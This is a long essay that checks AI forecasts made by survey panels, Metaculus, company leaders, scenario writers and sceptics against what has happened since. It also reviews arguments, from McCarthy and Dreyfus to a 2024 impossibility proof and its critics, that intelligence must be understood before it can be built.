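| Annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for leading AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026 |

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the panel answered this question in April and May 2026, the published record was 1.5 hours, and the panel expected it to roughly double by the end of the year. It did so three days before the survey closed, when METR, which measures time horizons, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

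Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He thinks the heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. The FrontierMath forecasts support his point about the public. In 2025, 23% of the experts expected AI to solve nearly all of that benchmark by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public. But superforecasters gave a slightly higher forecast than the experts for time horizons, so they didn't expect less progress on every question.

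Comparisons made before the deadline are biased towards finding that forecasts were too low. A record score can rise but not fall, so by October a forecast for December may already be too low, but it can't yet be shown to be too high. Todd says his own revenue forecast may turn out to be an overestimate. Old AGI forecasts have the opposite problem, because those that have come due can only have been too early. The survey for 2025 gives a fairer picture because all its questions had reached their deadlines, and its benchmark forecasts were about right.

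But the bias can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, and some forecasts whose dates have passed were also too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they have been right.

Even successful forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, made her forecasts for the year in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the time horizon at 50% success was clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She later decided she had also been too cautious about AI writing a paper for a top mathematics journal, though that case was less clear on closer inspection.

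In 2022 the panel's superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts on nearly every AI question, but they have started to adjust. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030. Conditional on AGI arriving this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

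### Metaculus's moving dates

Metaculus has collected AGI forecasts continuously since 2020, so its medians show how one community's views have changed. The forecasts cover two questions, one about a "weakly general" AI system and the other about a system that must pass harder tests.

| When the community forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI, harder tests |
|---|---|---|
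| 2020 | | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2026 | | About 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The second date fell by about thirty years between 2020 and October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has fallen by about nine more since. The date for weakly general AI has barely moved since 2022. Forecasters then expected about twelve years between the two systems, and now expect about three. So much of their recent change of mind is about how quickly more capable systems will follow the first weakly general one.

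The shift to earlier dates may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but the 2020 forecast and the current one can't both be close to the truth. If AGI arrives in 2031, the 2020 median will have been almost forty years too late.

Prediction markets have produced similar forecasts. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which draws on Metaculus and Manifold, listed a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. It also listed 80% before 2039 but only 78% before 2040, which is inconsistent if both questions define AGI the same way. Different people answer each question, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

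The community's record on AI questions that have come due is mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 such questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. In the later misses, they expected too little. The community then did well on MATH and MMLU in 2023. Prieto's own analysis covers 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, only 69 had a clear answer, and questions with distant deadlines were more likely to be among the rest. A good score on the questions that have come due may therefore be little evidence of accuracy in forecasts made many years ahead.

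### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. The first is that AI progress sped up around 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued.

Suppose an ability doubles once a year on the old trend and twice a year on the new one. After two years it will have grown 4-fold or 16-fold. A forecaster who assumes three doublings, midway between the two, will predict 8-fold growth, which is half the true figure if the fast trend lasts and double the true figure if it doesn't. That guess is reasonable if the two trends seem equally likely. But a forecaster who makes it on ten benchmarks will be wrong in the same direction on all ten. The recent run of low forecasts may therefore reflect one misjudgement about the pace of progress, repeated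 many times.

The second reason is that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Steady progress can produce this shape if it multiplies the odds of a correct answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by the same amount in each period. Here is an invented benchmark on which the odds quadruple every six months:

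| Months since the start | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% | 95% |

Someone who sees the score rise from 2% to 8% in six months might expect it to keep rising six points every six months. They would predict 20% for month 18, when the score is 57%. Todd made this kind of mistake. He didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

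Later on the same curve, people can make the opposite mistake and forecast too high. Someone who sees the score rise from 25% to 57% and expects another 32 points will predict 89% for month 24. The 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high for a similar reason. Some respondents thought the score was on the steep part of the curve and would soon approach its ceiling of about 90%, but it only reached 80.9%. Epoch AI could not find a clear reason for the shortfall. Flawed questions were probably not the main obstacle, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

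Forecasters can know the shape of the curve and still misjudge how fast a score will move along it. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. The score ended the year at 40.7%, then rose to 94% in the next nine months. The analyst had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump from 2% to about 25%. The first MATH forecasters had almost no trend to extend, because the score had barely moved before Minerva.

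Most of the forecasts that were too high were about things other than AI capabilities. The main exception was Steinhardt's test with altered pictures, where systems remained easier to fool than forecasters expected. Respondents to the 2025 survey, for example, expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about 50%. Some who gave much higher figures expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a surge of public concern within the year.

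## Did the boldest forecasts and the firmest doubts come true?

Few people have read a panel's median forecast. Most of the predictions people have heard came from company leaders and famous scientists, and the doubts came from a handful of critics. Both groups spoke publicly, so anyone can compare their statements with what happened.

### Scientists and company leaders

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
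|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Hospitals still short of radiologists |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have over a million driverless taxis on the road | End of 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
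| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly true, mainly in programming |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About 50% at Google that autumn |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | 75% at Google in April 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |

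Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called his forecast "completely obvious" and said people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss because the profession grew. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and one projection shows the supply growing another 25.7% by 2055.

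Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than people, but those figures measure how many people work as radiologists. Radiologists also choose which scans to take, talk to other doctors and perform procedures, so software could read images better than they do without replacing them. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His career advice was bad either way, because a student who followed it would have avoided a profession that still can't find enough people.

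Musk's two forecasts failed more clearly. In 2016 he also promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. His forecast about AI is harder to define, but it had not come true by the end of 2025 under any reasonable definition. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, scored little more than 50% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of AGI.

Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, "may" arrive in 2025. Because he said "may", the forecast can't strictly be called wrong, but it was roughly right about programming and early about most other work. General-purpose agents that book travel or order food found few users that year. Coding agents did much better. Annualized revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code was more than $500 million by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion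 by February 2026. At Anthropic, agents first worked more hours than people in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

### Amodei's 90%

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his three forecasts in one conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He did not say whose code he meant by the 90% figure. For the industry as a whole, the forecast missed its deadline and probably remains untrue, though nobody has measured the industry-wide share. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a similar figure from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

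A more generous test is whether the forecast came true at Anthropic. Seven months after making it, Amodei suggested that it had. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written "more than 80%" of newly merged code. Either Cherny exaggerated or he was counting something else. So even at the company that uses Claude most, there is no good evidence that AI reached 90% by the deadline.

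Though a year or so late, the forecast was still much closer than most people expected. John Gruber had saved it to laugh at a year later, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he wrote that AI probably was writing at least 90% of new lines of code. He thought Amodei's mistake was to make this sound more important than it was. But Amodei had added that programmers would still need to decide what to build, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure, which news reports usually left out.

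The "country of geniuses" is a more important forecast, and its deadline has not passed. Amodei meant AI systems as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote job, including tasks that take a person months. He predicted they would arrive within two to four years and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". He said he could be wrong if a war cut off the supply of chips, a market crash left AI companies short of money, or the new "reasoning" models turned out to work well only in areas like mathematics and programming.

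Anthropic has officially given an earlier date, early 2027, for something very similar. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a forecast, but criticises it for leaving the forecast vague and not saying what should happen along the way. It also judges the early date unlikely. Anthropic's own figures from September 2026 suggest it still had a long way to go. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in January. If that share keeps rising as quickly, Claude could be leading most of the work by mid-2027, but leading most of one company's research is still less than Amodei described.

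Every forecast in the table whose deadline has passed was too early, at least for most of the economy. Three of the four forecasters ran companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. But the size of the errors varies a lot. Musk's taxis were years late and arrived in tiny numbers, while Amodei was wrong by about a year at his own company. The claim that AI leaders always exaggerate therefore fairly describes the direction of the errors, but it doesn't help much in deciding how far to discount a particular forecast.

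### What 2026 Looks Like

Scenarios are easier to grade because they make many connected predictions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which told the story of AI year by year from 2022. He correctly predicted that companies would spend over $100 million on training a single model, that chatbots would become widely popular, that models would do better by writing out their reasoning, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips.

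Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the publication date could mistake the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. He was not a neutral judge, because he was by then working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario, but the specific predictions support his assessment.

The post's mistakes went in both directions. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but a Meta system reached about that level in 2022. He also expected AI-written propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological worlds. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, quotes one of his later co-authors admitting that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo predicted the technology better than its effects on society.

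One successful scenario is limited evidence of skill, since people remember the post largely because it turned out well. Other people also wrote scenarios about the 2020s in 2021, but nobody has collected them to see how unusual Kokotajlo's was. His next scenario is a fairer test because it attracted attention from the day it appeared.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. This speeds up progress so much that the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, in which the company either races ahead or slows down.

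Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace multiplier for each measurable quantity. A multiplier of 0.5 means that the quantity moved half as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, which gives a multiplier of roughly 2/6, or 0.33.

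| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results to get an overall pace of 58% to 66%, which they summarised as about 65%. Weighting each prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but they think that method is worse.

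The figure can be turned into dates if the pace stays the same. AI systems take over coding about 21 months after the scenario's publication, and superintelligence follows about a year after that. At 65% of the pace, the dates are

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

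By the summer of 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to about 75% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with a range of 70% to 90% depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. Some of the increase came from dropping older predictions, such as the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the slowest. They also found that the scenario was clearly wrong about one political event. It has China merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

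How much AI speeds up AI research matters most for the rest of the scenario, and it is also the hardest thing to measure. In February 2026, the speed-up was far behind the scenario's forecast. One of the scenario's authors explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the speed-up had not necessarily grown slowly since then.

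Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the same measure was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the lead would probably disappear. The measure went from the worst result to the best in nine months, partly because people changed their estimates of it, so it is weak support for either claim. The 75% figure is more reliable because most of it comes from prices and test scores, but those are weaker evidence of whether AI research is about to speed up.

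### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have each kept a record of their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
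| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The group set the scenario in 2027 because that was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, as Lifland explained on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026). By the time they published it, 2027 was only his modal date.

Some reporters still confuse that date with his median. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034 that January. It had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over the nine months after the scenario appeared. The 2034 date seems to come from the group's website, which at first displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions. By October, both men had moved their forecasts earlier, so the story was also badly out of date.

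AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons for the first of these moves. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one. The second reason depends on his judgement of what the model's performance means, and someone else could have seen the same performance without changing the estimate.

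In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagreed more about how long it could take, with Kokotajlo giving a 90% chance by April 2030 and Lifland giving the same chance by October 2070. After METR's estimate in November, the whole group expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

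Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks the move was in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks that people who changed their minds in November had missed evidence that had been public for months.

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about three years later during 2025 and has since moved most or all of the way back. Forecasters who revise their dates in both directions are at least responding to evidence, and his dates may be good summaries of what he knew at the time. But they are much less stable than a headline with a single year suggests.

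### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who dismissed Schmidt's mathematics forecast, published an essay in March 2022 called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning, the method behind every current language model, means training large neural networks on data. Marcus opened with Hinton's forecast about radiologists. He argued that making networks larger might already be giving smaller returns, and that progress would require combining them with older methods that manipulate symbols by rules.

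Marcus's essay set no deadline and named no test, so it can't be scored any more precisely than Musk's forecasts about intelligence. As a forecast of what networks would soon be able to do, it did badly. Minerva's large gain on the MATH benchmark came less than four months later, and GPT-4 followed within a year. Marcus has since said he was right about symbols, because newer models write and run computer code to solve problems. This argument has some merit, but companies reached this point by training much larger networks, which he had expected to bring diminishing returns.

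His dismissal of Schmidt is a clearer case, because OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 14 months later. Many experts also thought such a result was far away, but few said it was impossible to take seriously.

Marcus made a more careful argument in the summer of 2025, which he reprinted in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He listed faults of language models, including made-up facts, illegal chess moves, weak planning and poor judgement of their own reliability. He thought it absurd to expect all of these to be solved and the solutions put into use within three years. That period ends in the summer of 2028, so his main claim is still unresolved.

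Some items on the list are already out of date. He saw no evidence that AI could compete with human scientists and engineers except at menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. This went well beyond autocomplete, though people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

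Marcus's prediction that models would remain unreliable for years has held up better, though he was wrong to infer that they would remain weak. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude. That was up 50 percentage points in six months, but about one task in four still needed a correction or failed, an error rate at which a person would not be left to work alone on anything important.

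### Rodney Brooks

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has the most disciplined record of any prominent sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, and some "by" a certain year or "not in my lifetime". He has graded them every New Year's Day since, and plans to continue until 2050.

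A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event comes early, so a sceptic can protect his record by choosing distant dates. Brooks mostly avoided doing this. He predicted that no company would run driverless taxis in ten major American cities before 2025. At the time, carmakers were promising driverless cars for 2020 or 2021, and a year later Musk promised a million of them. Brooks's forecast was both correct and useful. Even at the end of 2025, Waymo, the leading company, served only about five cities.

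Brooks wrongly predicted that, before 2032, no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks correctly points out that people in a control centre still help the cars when they get stuck, which matters for the cost, but the cars do drive with nobody at the wheel.

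The doubters were therefore partly right about driverless cars. The last few percent of driving did take far longer than the first demonstrations suggested. Marcus noted in 2025 that Waymo's cars had been driving around Menlo Park, in California, for a decade but had not yet driven through a winter in Buffalo. Still, driverless cars arrived much earlier than Brooks had predicted, though much later than Musk had.

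Brooks grades his AI predictions carefully, but he can still be generous to himself. In 2018 he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 researchers would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. In January 2024 he counted language models as the next big thing and marked the prediction correct. Language models are deep learning, on a larger scale than anyone had tried in 2018. He had expected something to replace deep learning, and instead deep learning worked much better than he thought it would.

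### Capability and effect

Several of these forecasts predict both what AI will be able to do and what this will change. Hanania, a political commentator, thinks people who said AI would improve very fast "have clearly been correct". He finds this puzzling because he can't see the growth, the job losses or the changes in daily life that were supposed to follow.

AI companies' revenue grew faster than predicted, running slightly ahead of *AI 2027* and far ahead of what surveyed forecasters expected for 2025. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning by July 2026 is less than 0.1% of the world economy. Economic growth and employment have changed little, as most forecasters expected. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030.

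The gap has two plausible explanations. One is delay, because companies take time to reorganise and AI shifts the difficulty to a part of the job they have not yet adapted. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this in programming. They studied 300 million work events at 718 companies, comparing companies that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output and employment did not change to match. With AI agents, the main obstacle was checking the code. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes.

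If that is the explanation, the effects should grow as companies automate the checking too. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. AI may also be affecting hiring at the companies that use it most. Business Today reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires.

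The other explanation is that the work AI can't do limits the value of the work it can do. Suppose AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast and doesn't help with the remaining 20%. The job then takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, so the worker is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the worker would be only 5 times as fast. If checking the AI's output increases the human part from 20% to 30% of the original time, the gain falls from 3.6 to about 2.6. On this view, AI will keep having modest effects despite impressive benchmark scores until it can do nearly all of a job, and Marcus's concern about reliability is a reason to think that will take a long time.

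The figures for Anthropic fit the second explanation well. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. When asked in March, its researchers estimated that they were producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company suspects that estimate is too high. METR estimated a speedup of about two times in Anthropic's overall progress. These figures cover different months and measure different things, but the gain shrinks from code merged to researchers' output to overall progress.

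Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different expectations about the next few years. If the problem is delay, companies that adopted AI in 2024 and 2025 should soon show larger gains in output with the models they already have. The gains should stay small if the limit is instead the work still left to humans, until new models can take over the checking and the decisions about what to build.

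## Must we understand intelligence before we can build it?

Most forecasters of near-term AGI assume that companies can reach it by improving systems that nobody fully understands. If we must understand intelligence before we can build it, these forecasters are leaving out a step that could take decades.

The founders of AI started from a similar idea. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Stanford News (2011) quotes the proposal in its obituary of John McCarthy, the main author. Under this plan, researchers would describe intelligence before building a machine to simulate it.

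### 1.7 Einsteins

McCarthy came to think that the description was a long way off. Muehlhauser traced his best-known remark to a 1977 article, in which McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He asked for "1.7 Einsteins" and three tenths of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. The numbers differ in later versions, either because McCarthy varied the joke or because other people did. Markoff's *New York Times* obituary (2011) has 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project, and Moravec remembered two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

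The joke's serious point is that the scientific discoveries have to come before the big project. The Manhattan Project could turn money into a bomb because physicists had already discovered nuclear fission and worked out that a chain reaction might be possible. McCarthy thought AI had no such foundation. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson 1984) reports a 1984 interview in which he said that one brilliant idea might be enough. But he thought AI was more likely to resemble genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's pea plants to the structure of DNA.

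Twenty years later, McCarthy still doubted that scale would help. In slides for a talk, he wrote that neither computers a thousand times faster nor bigger neural networks would produce human-level AI (McCarthy, 2004). He thought understanding was the best route to AI, but he also wrote that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level without anyone gaining the understanding that his own logic-based approach would require.

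Some optimists also accepted that we must understand intelligence before we can build it. Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* quotes Kurzweil as saying in 2006 that powerful hardware would not be enough, because "we need to understand the principles of operation of the human intelligence". Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft and a critic of Kurzweil's dates, wrote in 2011 that researchers would need a scientific understanding of human cognition before they could create advanced software. They disagreed only about how long this would take. Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain at an accelerating pace, while Allen thought they had barely begun.

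The physicist David Deutsch made a stronger version of the claim in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He was sure that AGI is possible, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thought the field had made no progress towards it, because nobody understood how people create new explanations. He considered this a philosophical problem that no amount of computing power or training could solve. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of progress. Deutsch could answer that proving a statement someone else has proposed is different from inventing an explanation nobody had thought of.

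Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" that people make overconfident forecasts about AI partly because they misjudge what intelligence involves. They treat success at one narrow task as a step towards general ability, and they assume that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. They also describe programs with words like "understand" that overstate what the programs can do, and they overlook how much human thought depends on having a body.

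The evidence supports Mitchell's diagnosis better than her conclusion. Surveyed researchers made the second mistake on her list when they expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a famous mathematical problem, but that mistake made them too pessimistic about mathematics. A poor understanding of intelligence can make forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic, and since 2021 most of the large errors in forecasts of what AI can do on a computer have been underestimates.

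### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), gave the most detailed early argument that AI researchers had misunderstood intelligence. Dreyfus noted that work in every part of the field had started with quick successes and then stalled. A chess program by Herbert Simon and two colleagues, which had encouraged bold predictions, lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

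Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. Programmers had to break a task into separate, unambiguous facts and rules, and much of human thinking cannot be divided up this way. For example, whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming. Some of these depend in turn on which other pieces are in danger, so a complete definition of danger would be circular. A program with a crude definition would play badly. A human player avoids the problem by making the idea of danger only as precise as the position requires.

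Dreyfus therefore expected digital computers to do well at rote association and simple logic, to make limited progress in chess, and to make no progress in everyday activities such as using language. He thought those activities would require a different kind of machine, whose only existing example was the "little-understood human brain".

Dreyfus was wrong about chess, where Deep Blue won with hand-written rules and an enormous search through possible moves. He was half right about language. Decades of work on hand-written rules, including the Cyc project, failed to produce common sense, but the systems that now handle everyday language run on digital computers. Dreyfus had observed that people learn such skills from examples and use them without consulting rules, and language models also learn from examples.

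Dreyfus wrongly assumed that because a digital computer works in small, exact steps, its programmer must also divide the task into small, exact rules. In a neural network the exact steps are multiplications and additions, and no single number has to stand for "danger" or for the meaning of a word. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a machine whose components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That description fits neural networks well. Both men expected such a machine to require new hardware, but it turned out to be possible in software.

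Dreyfus ended by comparing AI research to alchemy, as his title does. Alchemists extracted mercury from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. People eventually made gold from other metals, but only after they understood the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus admitted that he could not prove AI research would fail.

### A proof of impossibility?

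Almost sixty years later, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they said was such a proof, at least for AI that learns from data (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*). They argue that creating human-like AI this way is computationally intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a reasonable time once the situations the AI has to handle become complex. They conclude that any systems people build in the near future are "at best decoys".

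They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she can process. Each pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that responds in a human-like way slightly more often than random choice would:

P(human-like response) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible responses, |Bₛ| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it does not shrink too fast as n grows. If 20 out of 1,000 responses would be human-like, random choice succeeds 2% of the time, and Ingenia has to do a little better than that.

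The proof shows that even this would be too hard, by linking it to a puzzle that computer scientists consider intractable. In the puzzle, someone is given examples labeled yes or no. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat a coin toss, she would know that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle is intractable, no such learning method can exist.

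Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The examples in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of cryptographic functions, whose inputs are extremely hard to recover. Human behaviour is much more structured; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learning method could therefore work well on human behaviour but fail on the puzzle, without solving any intractable problem. The proof rules out only a method that can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew was impossible.

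Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so someone could replace human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same argument would apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivial.

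He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown mathematically that human behaviour is easy enough to learn. But any repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. A Neerlandistiek (2024) report on one of van Rooij's talks includes a similar limit, saying that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network design, so the theorem leaves open whether they can find good enough ones without a theory of intelligence.

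In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue on different grounds that advanced AI is impossible. They hold that no mathematical model can capture the behaviour of complex systems such as people, or cope with open-ended environments where the past is a poor guide to the future. Even if they are right that nobody can model a person accurately, an AI system might do a lawyer's work without predicting what any particular lawyer would do. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data. That is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but leaked questions can't explain how AI systems have solved problems that nobody had solved before.

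### What training requires

The strongest evidence against the building claim is the way companies now make AI. They use gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model has billions of weights, which start out random. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Feed the network a piece of text and have it give a probability for each possible next word.
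2. Compare this with the word that came next. The lower the probability the network gave that word, the larger the error.
3. Calculate, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger.
4. Move every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.

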